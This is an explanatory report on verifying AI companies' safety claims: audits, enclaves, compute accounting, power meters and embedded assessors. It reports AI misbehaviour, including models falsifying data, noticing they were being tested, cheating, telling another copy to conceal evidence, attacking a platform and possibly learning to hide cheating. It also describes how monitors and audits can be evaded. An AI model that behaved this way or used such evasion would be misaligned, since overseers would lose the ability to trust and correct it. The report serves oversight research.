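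In practice the chances are not independent, because colleagues may all hold shares that would lose value, or may all have seen what happened to the last person who complained. Legal protection and bounties can counter these deterrents, but a bounty would have to be large to tempt someone with millions of dollars in shares, and payments also attract false claims. Even an honest employee can be mistaken, as the PCAOB points out, and some accusers have other motives. An auditor should treat a tip as a reason to look in a particular place and should not report it as a finding until other evidence supports it.

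Tips are valuable partly because they can provide evidence that the company didn't select. In the example of 990 disclosed systems, an engineer who mentions one system missing from the list gives the auditor more useful evidence than the whole list did.

### When a company refuses access

A company that cannot falsify a record may refuse to show it. Brundage and colleagues cite two accounting standards as precedents for drawing an adverse inference from an unjustified refusal, but the standards support a more cautious response. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, an auditor whose work is restricted may have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one, and explain why in the report. Under the IAASB's *ISA 705 Revised*, auditors who cannot get enough evidence must decline to give an opinion if any undetected misstatements could be both material and pervasive.

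An adverse inference goes further than a disclaimer because it treats the refusal as evidence that something is wrong. How strong that evidence is depends on how often honest companies refuse. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a company is hiding something, and a company with something to hide would refuse a certain request 80% of the time. A refusal would raise the suspicion to about 31% if honest companies refused the same request 20% of the time, but only to about 13% if they refused it 60% of the time, perhaps to protect trade secrets.

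A deceptive company can therefore defeat adverse inference by making refusals look normal. It can cite privacy or security to refuse every sensitive request, including those where it has nothing to hide, and encourage the rest of the industry to do the same. Standard access terms would help, because a refusal would then stand out. It would also help to offer the company a safer way to comply, such as letting one auditor read the document on the company's premises, because a second refusal would have fewer innocent explanations.

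At the very least, the public report should state the refusal. If the company can redact it, readers will see an unqualified conclusion without learning what access the company refused.

### Whether moderate access is enough

When METR reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report in 2025, some AI safety researchers thought that a careful risk report, reviewed by outsiders with moderate access, could probably give a reasonably accurate picture of the risks if AI companies and their employees did not brazenly lie. They were less sure this would work once the risks were larger and companies were under more pressure. METR similarly warned that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

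The case for the optimistic view is good at present. Telling a brazen lie in a large company is risky because many people may know the truth. Honest errors are probably much more common than lies, and auditors with moderate access find many of them, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports showed. Guarding against every possible fraud would cost far more and would expose company secrets to more outsiders.

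But even if nobody brazenly lies, subtler deception is still possible. The cherry-picking that Chou and colleagues describe involves no false document, and they assume that developers want to avoid being caught in an outright lie. A company could train 50 versions of a model, submit the best-behaved one and truthfully answer every question about it. A reviewer with moderate access would have to think to ask about the other 49.

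Companies are also most likely to lie when they have something to hide. Consider 100 companies, ten of which have a serious problem, and a review that catches a problem 80% of the time if the company is honest but only 5% if it lies. If all the companies are honest, the reviews miss two of the ten problems on average. If half of the companies with problems lie, 95 of the 100 companies are still honest, but the reviews miss almost six of the ten problems on average.

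How well moderate access works therefore depends less on how honest AI companies generally are than on what a company would do if the truth would delay its most important release or break a treaty. Deeper access and outside evidence are most valuable in those cases. An auditor with moderate access can still do useful work there, but the conclusion should include the sentence "We assumed that nobody at the company was deliberately misleading us" and a plain account of what the company stood to lose from an unfavourable result.

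## Technical proof that does not rest on the company's word

Some evidence would be hard to fake even if everyone at a company were lying. A chip can sign a record of the software it runs, and a mathematical proof can show that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. Brundage and colleagues rely on tools like these at AAL-3 and AAL-4. Each tool proves a narrow statement, usually much narrower than the one the auditor cares about, and the auditor still has to make some assumptions.

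### Checking that customers get the audited model

After testing a model, an auditor may want to know whether the company serves the same one to the public. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao et al., 2024) treats this as a two-sample test, a standard check of whether two sets of data come from the same source. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the audited model and to the public API, then compares the answers.

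One simple measure of similarity counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, which is a word or part of a word. The auditor averages this over pairs of answers from the audited model, over pairs from the API, and over mixed pairs. If the models are identical, the mixed pairs should be as similar as the rest. The difference is called the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

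Here x and x′ are answers from the audited model, y and y′ are answers from the API, k is the similarity between two answers, and E means the average. Suppose the answers are one word long, and the audited model answers "yes" 80% of the time but the API only 60%. Two answers from the audited model match 68% of the time, two from the API 52%, and a mixed pair 56%, so MMD² is 0.68 + 0.52 − 1.12, or 0.08. To see whether chance could explain this gap, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and counts how often the gap is at least as large.

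A positive result shows that, on these prompts and in this period, the API's answers differed from the audited model's by more than chance would explain. A clean result shows only that the auditor detected no difference. A company could make a difference harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If it diverts a share q of requests, MMD² is multiplied by q², so diverting 10% would cut MMD² in the example from 0.08 to 0.0008.

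*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test rarely caught quantised versions of smaller models, which are compressed to cut running costs. Its detection rate was always below 20% and usually about 5%, the rate an auditor would get by flagging 5% of services at random. The test can also wrongly suggest a swap, because two services running the same model on different software can give noticeably different answers. The auditor therefore has to assume that the software is the same, and also that the company doesn't treat the auditor's requests specially.

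### Tamper-evident logs and proofs of training

A tamper-evident log lets an auditor detect later changes to a record. The company's software computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of every entry. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last fingerprint is its root. Once the company has published the root, it can't alter an entry without changing the root. To show that an entry belongs to a log of a million, the company has to supply only about 20 fingerprints.

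The log proves that an entry has not changed since the company published the root. The entry may still have been false from the start, and staff may have left other entries out. A company could also keep two logs and give different people different roots, so the root has to be somewhere everyone can see.

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed using similar records to check how a company trained a model. In their "proof of training data", the company hands over its data, its code and checkpoints from the run. The verifier repeats parts of the training and checks that each part leads from one checkpoint to the next. Models also tend to do unusually well on data they have just seen, which gives the verifier another way to check that the company used the data it claims.

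*SciCheck* (2026) describes a version that makes it harder to prepare for the check:

1. The trainer divides the run into short segments and saves the weights at the start and end of each, along with the order of the data.
2. After each pass through the data, the trainer puts these records into a Merkle tree and publishes the root.
3. The segments to check are drawn at random, using a number that did not exist when the trainer published the root.
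4. The verifier restores the weights from the start of each chosen segment, repeats the training, and measures how far the result is from the recorded end.

The trainer can delete the segments that were not drawn, which saves a lot of storage. But spot checks can easily miss small changes. If a company slipped harmful data into 20 of 10,000 segments and the verifier repeated 100 segments drawn at random, the verifier would have about an 18% chance of repeating at least one of the 20.

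The verifier can then state that "in the segments we repeated, this data and code turned these starting weights into these final weights, within a small numerical error". That conclusion doesn't cover runs the company never recorded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also lists as an open problem how to detect data and code designed to fool partial repeats.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. It lets an auditor and a company run a test together while each keeps its own material secret. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how this works:

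1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. Each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next one before starting it. The chip signs the list of fingerprints, which is called an attestation report.
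4. The auditor supplies a new random number that the report must include, so that the company can't reuse an old report. The auditor then compares the fingerprints with those of software they have reviewed.
5. If everything matches, the auditor sends in the test questions and the company sends in the weights. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The attestation report proves that "a genuine chip was running exactly this software", but the auditor still has to assume that the manufacturer has kept its keys secret, that it isn't colluding with the cloud provider, and that the software has no serious flaws. The company also chooses which weights to load, so they may not be the ones customers use.

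In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's secret tests. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call, but only 71 seconds of that was spent moving the data, running the test and returning the results.

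The Google pilot reported in August 2026 used material that was actually secret. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes benchmarks, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested the model with its own prompts about harmful content. AVERI's test ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Trask, Messing and colleagues put the overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia, not the pilot.

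*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), which announced the pilot, says without qualification that Google could not see the test prompts. The technical report is more cautious. AVERI knowingly accepted a setup in which it could not inspect all the code that ran Gemini, because some of it was proprietary. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report. AVERI therefore relied partly on Google for the proof that Google could not read its prompts. The setup still protected the prompts much better than an ordinary API would have.

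The largest models need many chips, and Trask, Messing and colleagues leave large clusters to future work. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the enclave added 33% to 38% to the running time when the auditors' software was also recording the model's internal activity, compared with 5% to 7% in ordinary use. Their company sells the enclave service used in the test, but the larger slowdown is plausible because the recording software makes the processor and the AI chips exchange many more messages, which all have to be encrypted. A slowdown of about a third is tolerable for an audit that lasts a few days.

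Companies already run AI products in enclaves. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service with a public list of the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. If an AI company did this for its main product, an auditor could compare the fingerprint of the deployed weights with that of the audited ones and would not need the statistical test.

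Someone still has to review the software that a matching fingerprint identifies, because the match is only as reassuring as that review. The security firm Trail of Bits examined the enclave system that handles AI requests in WhatsApp and found 28 issues, eight of them serious enough that attackers could have got around the privacy protections (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Such reviews are a lot of work. Another firm, NCC Group (2025), spent 100 person-days on a review of Google's Private AI Compute that did not cover the underlying enclave platform.

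### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. The company first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one set of model weights but keeps them secret. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produce that answer to the given prompt. The auditor can check the proof mathematically, without trusting a chip manufacturer.

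These proofs take a lot of computation. In 2024, Sun and colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. An auditor might use such proofs to spot-check a few answers, but a company could hardly supply one with every reply to a customer.

The company also chooses which weights to commit to. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) mentions research showing that a "hollow" model can pass these proofs with little computation. A valid proof therefore doesn't show that the company's chips were occupied by the work it declared. The auditor has to examine the chips themselves to establish that.

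### Adding up the chip-hours

An auditor starts compute accounting by adding up the uses of compute that a company has declared and estimating the typical error in each figure. Suppose the company reports that it ran 100,000 H100 chips for 100 days, or 240 million chip-hours. In this example, the typical error is 2% for the total, 5% for training, and 10% for deployment and idle time.

| | Chip-hours (millions) | Typical error (millions) |
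|---|---|---|
| Total | 240 | 4.8 |
| Declared training | 120 | 6.0 |
| Declared deployment | 90 | 9.0 |
| Idle time and repairs | 18 | 1.8 |
| Unexplained remainder | 12 | 12.0 |

If the errors are independent, the typical error in the remainder is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 12 million.

To find out how large a model the company could have trained with the remainder, the auditor can use a formula from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026):

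computation = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit format. If training achieves 40% of that, the remaining 12 million chip-hours amount to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. An American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A training run of that size would take about 70 million chip-hours, far more than the 12 million that remain.

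The remainder is also poor evidence of a smaller hidden run. With these errors, an honest company would show a remainder of at least 12 million about 16% of the time. Crashed jobs and unlogged experiments could easily explain the remainder. The auditor should ask for the missing job records without accusing anyone.

Measurement error also limits how small a hidden run the auditor could notice. Suppose the auditor investigates only remainders above 1.645 times the typical error, or about 20 million chip-hours, so that 5% of honest companies face an investigation. The auditor would notice a hidden run 95% of the time if it were twice that size, about 39 million chip-hours or 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The auditor would notice a run of 10²⁵ operations only about 14% of the time. If the company had twice as many chips and the same percentage errors, the smallest run the auditor could reliably notice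 would double to about 79 million chip-hours, more than the 10²⁶ run needs.

A remainder of zero would not prove that the company did no undeclared work, because the company could hide that work inside a declared project. Suppose the company claims that its training achieved 30% of the chips' peak speed and therefore took 120 million chip-hours. If training actually achieved 45%, it took only 80 million, which leaves 40 million for something else. The auditor could ask why the declared work was so slow, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that companies commonly reach about 50%. The auditor could also repeat part of the work and time it.

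### What power meters can add

An auditor who distrusts the company's logs can put a meter on the power supply. The meter doesn't depend on the company's chips or software, and every operation uses energy. But the energy per operation varies greatly. When Kimpson and colleagues measured an Nvidia A100 chip, changing the number format alone changed it by a factor of 13.5. A company could therefore do more work than it declared and still use a plausible amount of energy for the declared work.

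They calculated the maximum amount of hidden work that a meter could fail to rule out, as a share of the work the chip could do in the declared format.

| What the auditor knows | Hidden work not ruled out |
|---|---|
| Energy used and the format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also the energy the declared work needs, from repeating it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Also that any hidden work resembles two tested types of AI computation | 0.071 |
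| Also that the chip was never cold and idle | 0.059 |

The first figure exceeds 1 because hidden work could use a faster format. These figures are upper limits that a company might not be able to reach, but in a real test the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The lower figures also require the auditor to know the chip's clock speed, and no method for observing it is ready to use. If the auditor doesn't know the clock speed, repeating the declared work leaves the limit at about 1.

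All this concerns one chip, and Kimpson and colleagues don't extend it to a whole data centre. Even if the most favourable figure held for the 100,000 chips in the example, about 5 × 10²⁵ operations could still be hidden.

Meters may be better at showing what kind of work is running. Training on many chips alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, so its power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data to test a method that follows this rhythm as it drifts. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of disguised runs. The disguise also made small-scale training need 93% to 267% more computing to get the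 same result. However, the method detects a regular rhythm, not training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can set it off.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current to AI chips for 23.4 hours. A program that had learned to recognize permitted work caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among it, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the company secretly trained a model while the auditor was recording the permitted work, the program could learn to treat training as normal and later miss it, without raising any false alarms that might alert the auditor. The auditor therefore needs to control the recording of permitted work as well as the meter.

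### Can these tools give "treaty-grade" assurance?

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-4 as providing "treaty-grade" confirmation of a company's risk profile. Individually, these tools fall well short of that, because they can prove a record is unaltered without proving it is complete.

A tool may also measure the wrong thing. If a treaty limited training to 10²⁶ operations, meters might show that everyone complied even though someone had trained a dangerous model with fewer operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that checking compliance with a technical rule is a separate task from showing that the rule reduces the danger.

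Inspectors could make up for incomplete records by counting the hardware independently. They could track random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and compare the number of chips sold with the number in declared data centres. This would make a large secret data centre much harder to build, but the count would have to be very accurate. Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If inspectors lost track of 5% of 2 million chips, the missing 100,000 could supply the whole company in the chip-hours example.

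Inspectors can also search for buildings that house hidden chips. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that even 16 H100s with their cooling use about as much electricity as 20 American homes. If the chips have their own meter, they should stand out because they keep drawing power at night, when most businesses use much less. A company could hide them behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall estimates that searching for chips hidden this way would in many scenarios take around 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the American workplace safety agency carries out.

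A single large site would be easier to find. Training a model with 10²⁷ operations in two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, and only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to hide that. These estimates leave out sites with their own off-grid power, and nobody has tried Parshall's method in a national search for AI chips. But electricity companies have used similar methods to find illegal cannabis farms that use about as much power as the 16-chip cluster, and in British Columbia this helped cut electricity theft by more than 80%.

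*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends combining six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Each layer might be able to verify compliance on its own once fully developed. The layers also protect one another. For example, a government that wanted to tamper with chip designs would need the help of engineers, any of whom might report it.

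Like audit teams, the layers add less protection if they share a weakness. Suppose every layer relies on the same list of data centres, and there is a 10% chance that the list leaves out a secret one. Adding more layers that use this list could not reduce the chance of missing that data centre below 10%, so an independent source for the list would help more than another sensor.

As of December 2026, the tools that work at frontier scale are mostly those that prove the least. Anyone can run a statistical test on a public API, and companies run some commercial AI services in enclaves. The demonstrations closest to a real audit covered one small Google model and an open model on eight chips. The power measurements come from individual chips and simulations. Kimpson and colleagues note that the tamper-resistant monitoring software needed to trust a chip's own readings does not exist yet. *Verifying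 International Agreements on AI* estimates that precise outside monitoring might require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every chip.

AAL-4 would require tools like these to work together across a whole company while experts tried to defeat them, so the January 2026 forecast that it might be ready by late 2027 looks too optimistic. Proof of a narrower claim, that a company has done no very large training run in its declared data centres, could be ready much sooner, especially if the auditor can count the chips and repeat some of the work.

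Whether that would be enough for a treaty depends on how much a country could gain from cheating that inspectors might miss. That gain is likely to grow, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Parshall uses a current rate of about a threefold reduction a year. At that rate, a model that takes 70 million chip-hours today would take about 23 million next year. The auditor in the chip-hours example would almost certainly notice the larger run but have only about a 60% chance of noticing the smaller one.

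## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

Cryptographic proofs and power meters can help show what a company's chips computed, but an outsider has to spend time with the company's people and tools to learn things like whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitoring system. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside a company with employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues argue that this allows deeper and more flexible assessments than testing from outside, with stronger security controls.

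Readers can learn very little from short tests of nearly finished models. Apollo Research had three days to test a late version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could read its chain of thought on only two. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it remarked on being tested in 41% to 51% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

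Such tests can also come too late. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents attacked a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

How much the public learns from an assessment depends on the terms of the assessor's agreement as well as the assessor's access. If a company opened every file to an assessor for a year but kept the right to block the report, the assessor might become very confident while the public gained no assurance. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it accepted terms that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material,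 and METR changed no conclusions. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability" (METR, 2026).

### The September pledges and what followed

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack came out, Anthropic said it would bring in embedded evaluators. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum six days later cites similar calls from Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. OpenAI then published four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives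 the company time to fix problems before publication.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Сизов (2026) reports these terms in a Ukrainian account of the announcement, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на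 рівні співробітників*.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in the largest banks. The comparison fits the working setup, such as desks and laptops, better than it fits METR's authority, because a bank can't send its examiners away, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

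| Assessor and company | People and time | Subject | One important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October | Models, safety practices and risk management | Redactions in set categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Pre-approved staff contacts |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Misbehaviour during training; monitoring of models | A single training run in the first phase |
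| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | Monitoring and debugging of training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The OpenAI agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also review selected alignment tests, many transcripts of earlier runs, and safety case documents. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and the two organizations intend to conduct a fuller assessment in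 early 2027.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to make these agreements. But he sees them as a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI says they meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a separate set of company pledges, and he finds that claim plausible.

### Two ways to look for misbehaviour

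On 14 October, METR published its own proposal for such work, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It covers three questions: how misaligned a company's models are, whether its agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. For the first question, assessors survey the misbehaviour the company has recorded. They then test whether that record understates the problem, because training may have suppressed evidence of something worse.

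METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows why it wants the second step. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found these reports partly reassuring, because a company that notices clumsy misbehaviour would probably also notice systematic power-seeking. But it warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might only have learned to evade detection. METR argued that evaluators can't settle this by testing a model shortly before release, because they would need deep access to internal systems.

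An assessor can use a simple method from wildlife counting to estimate how many incidents a record is missing. Suppose OpenAI's monitors flagged 60 incidents in a set of transcripts. An assessor searches the same transcripts without seeing the flags and finds 40 incidents, 24 of which the monitors had also flagged. The monitors caught 60% of what the assessor found. If they caught the same share of all incidents, there were about 100, and the record is missing 40. This estimate will be too low if some incidents are too well hidden for either search, or if the two searches use similar methods and so tend to catch the same incidents.

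Under the OpenAI agreement, METR would apply its approach to the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its attempts. METR would set its own priorities within that run and have samples of the checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and the monitoring records. By comparing checkpoints, it could check whether training had mostly taught the model to hide its cheating, which is the pattern it fears. That would be the case if visible cheating fell by 90% between two checkpoints but cheating that only a determined search could expose fell by 10%. Even if METR found the record complete, it would know only how one model behaved during one run, which is far from an assurance that the model is safe.

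Apollo starts from what a developer would have to be able to claim. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
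3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. Suppose the company's monitors would notice half of all attempts. If a model made ten independent attempts, the chance that all of them escaped notice would be only 0.1%, but a single attempt would have a 50% chance. A single attempt is enough to make the "never" in the third claim false, so a clean record supports that claim only if detection is close to certain. Apollo plans one public report on training incentives and another on testing, internal use and detectability, which at least keeps these three claims together.

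METR's approach seems better suited to finding problems that nobody thought to list. Apollo's gives readers specific claims to hold the company to, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim. Comparing a broad claim with the access granted also shows how much of the claim the assessor could not check. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo could refute the first claim by finding a harmful incentive in that part, but it could not confirm the claim for the rest of the model's training or for other models.

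### An engineer's remark over lunch

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose Apollo is testing the claim that no model attempted subversion during internal use. The monitoring records from June to November show no attempts. Over lunch, an engineer mentions that monitoring was off for one group of agents for most of August. What readers learn about this gap depends on what happens next.

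| What happens next | What Apollo could publish |
|---|---|
| OpenAI attests to the gap | "We found no attempts, but OpenAI confirms that it did not monitor one group of agents for most of August." |
| OpenAI declines, but Apollo finds the gap in the logs | "We found no attempts, but the logs show that nobody monitored one group of agents for most of August." |
| OpenAI declines, and Apollo can't see the relevant logs | "OpenAI declined to attest to information that bears on this claim. We cannot conclude that it holds for all internal use." |
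| The engineer never tells Apollo | "We found no attempts in the records we examined." |

In the third case, Apollo knows what is probably wrong, but readers can't tell whether the missing information concerns a trivial fault or a month without monitoring. Readers therefore can't be as confident as Apollo about what is wrong, even though nobody restricted Apollo's access to the engineer.

The fourth case is worse, because nobody outside the company knows that anything is missing, and it could easily happen. NPR reports that OpenAI approves in advance the staff whom Apollo may talk to, and that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Many engineers would rather keep quiet than talk to assessors with OpenAI involved.

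The rule has a sensible purpose, since a careful auditor would not publish a lunchtime remark without corroboration anyway. But the company under assessment can supply or withhold that corroboration. Suppose Apollo hears ten reassuring remarks and ten worrying ones, and can't independently establish any of them. If OpenAI attests to nine of the reassuring remarks and three of the worrying ones, three-quarters of the published remarks will be reassuring, compared with half of those Apollo heard. Apollo could correct some of this bias by reporting, if the terms allow it, that OpenAI declined eight requests, seven of them about worrying remarks.

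Pre-approval causes a similar bias before anyone speaks. If 200 employees worked on the systems in question and ten of them knew about a problem, Apollo would have about a 66% chance of meeting at least one of the ten by interviewing 20 employees at random. If managers chose the 20 and the ten worked on a team that nobody thought relevant, the chance would be zero. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, which helps when they already know whom to ask for.

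Transluce's agreement allows it to examine an internal-only model but not to publish results about it. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed 20% of deceptive answers from a released model and 60% from an unreleased one, the public would see only the first figure. Its published results therefore may not apply to OpenAI's newest models, which are the ones most likely to be doing research inside the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the full findings. This is a safeguard against managers hiding bad news, but it gives outsiders no evidence.

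### The first published report

By early December, the OpenAI pilots had produced no public reports. METR had published one high-access assessment of Anthropic, on 5 November, about how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the assessment, a broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier, which covered only narrow categories. METR lists a risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October, so older terms may have applied. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence, saying this was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk and state where they depended on redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

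Anthropic's reason is reasonable, since a report on how to speed up AI research could make the danger worse. But the redactions hid the evidence readers most needed to see. METR explains that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain. Readers can't check METR's interpretation, so they have to trust its judgement. Someone who expected METR to make such judgements correctly 80% of the time, and had no other evidence, could be no more than about 80% confident in the conclusion, however much METR had seen.

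In its earlier report on four companies, METR could state that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Six months later, METR had deeper access to a single company but could publish a smaller share of its best evidence. This may become common, because the more an assessor sees, the more of it will be secret. If so, deeper access will improve the assessor's knowledge faster than the public's.

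### What independence requires

Money is the most obvious threat to independence, and the two best-documented assessors have largely dealt with it. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but the companies give it free use of their models. It doesn't need a fee from them, since in August it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. Transluce is also unpaid, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

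Ownership is a problem mainly for Goodfire. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter also rules out other significant business between the two. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. An assessment written mainly for OpenAI's researchers provides little assurance to anyone else, although Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer and plans to publish some of what it learns.

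Social ties are harder to avoid in a small field. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the research centre that METR then belonged to. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives at the time, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. Readers have a right to know about a connection like this, though it does not show that anyone softened a finding. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which address some of the risk of people moving between the company and its assessors.

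A company can also put pressure on an assessor without offering anything, because it can withdraw access. An honest team might soften a harsh paragraph if it thinks the paragraph could lose it next year's assessment and sincerely believes it will do more good by staying. If it makes the same choice every year, its harsh criticism is never published. METR has admitted that its reliance on good relationships with companies affected some of its decisions about redactions.

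To reduce this pressure, the forum's letter asks companies to shield evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. It also asks that evaluators have full editorial control and unfiltered communication with boards, that they come from several organisations with different expertise, and that they be able to say where they disagree with one another. It would allow redactions only temporarily and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.

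OpenAI meets some of these conditions. It has chosen several organisations. Transluce has editorial control and can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives or directly to the Safety and Security Committee. But OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property "and other non-public information", which is much broader than the letter would allow. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, but a company could use them to exclude a critic.

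Giving the company time to fix problems before publication is easier to defend. If assessors find a way around a monitoring system, publishing it immediately might help someone exploit it. The final report should then describe both the original flaw and the repair, because otherwise readers will learn only what the company was like after the assessors had improved it.

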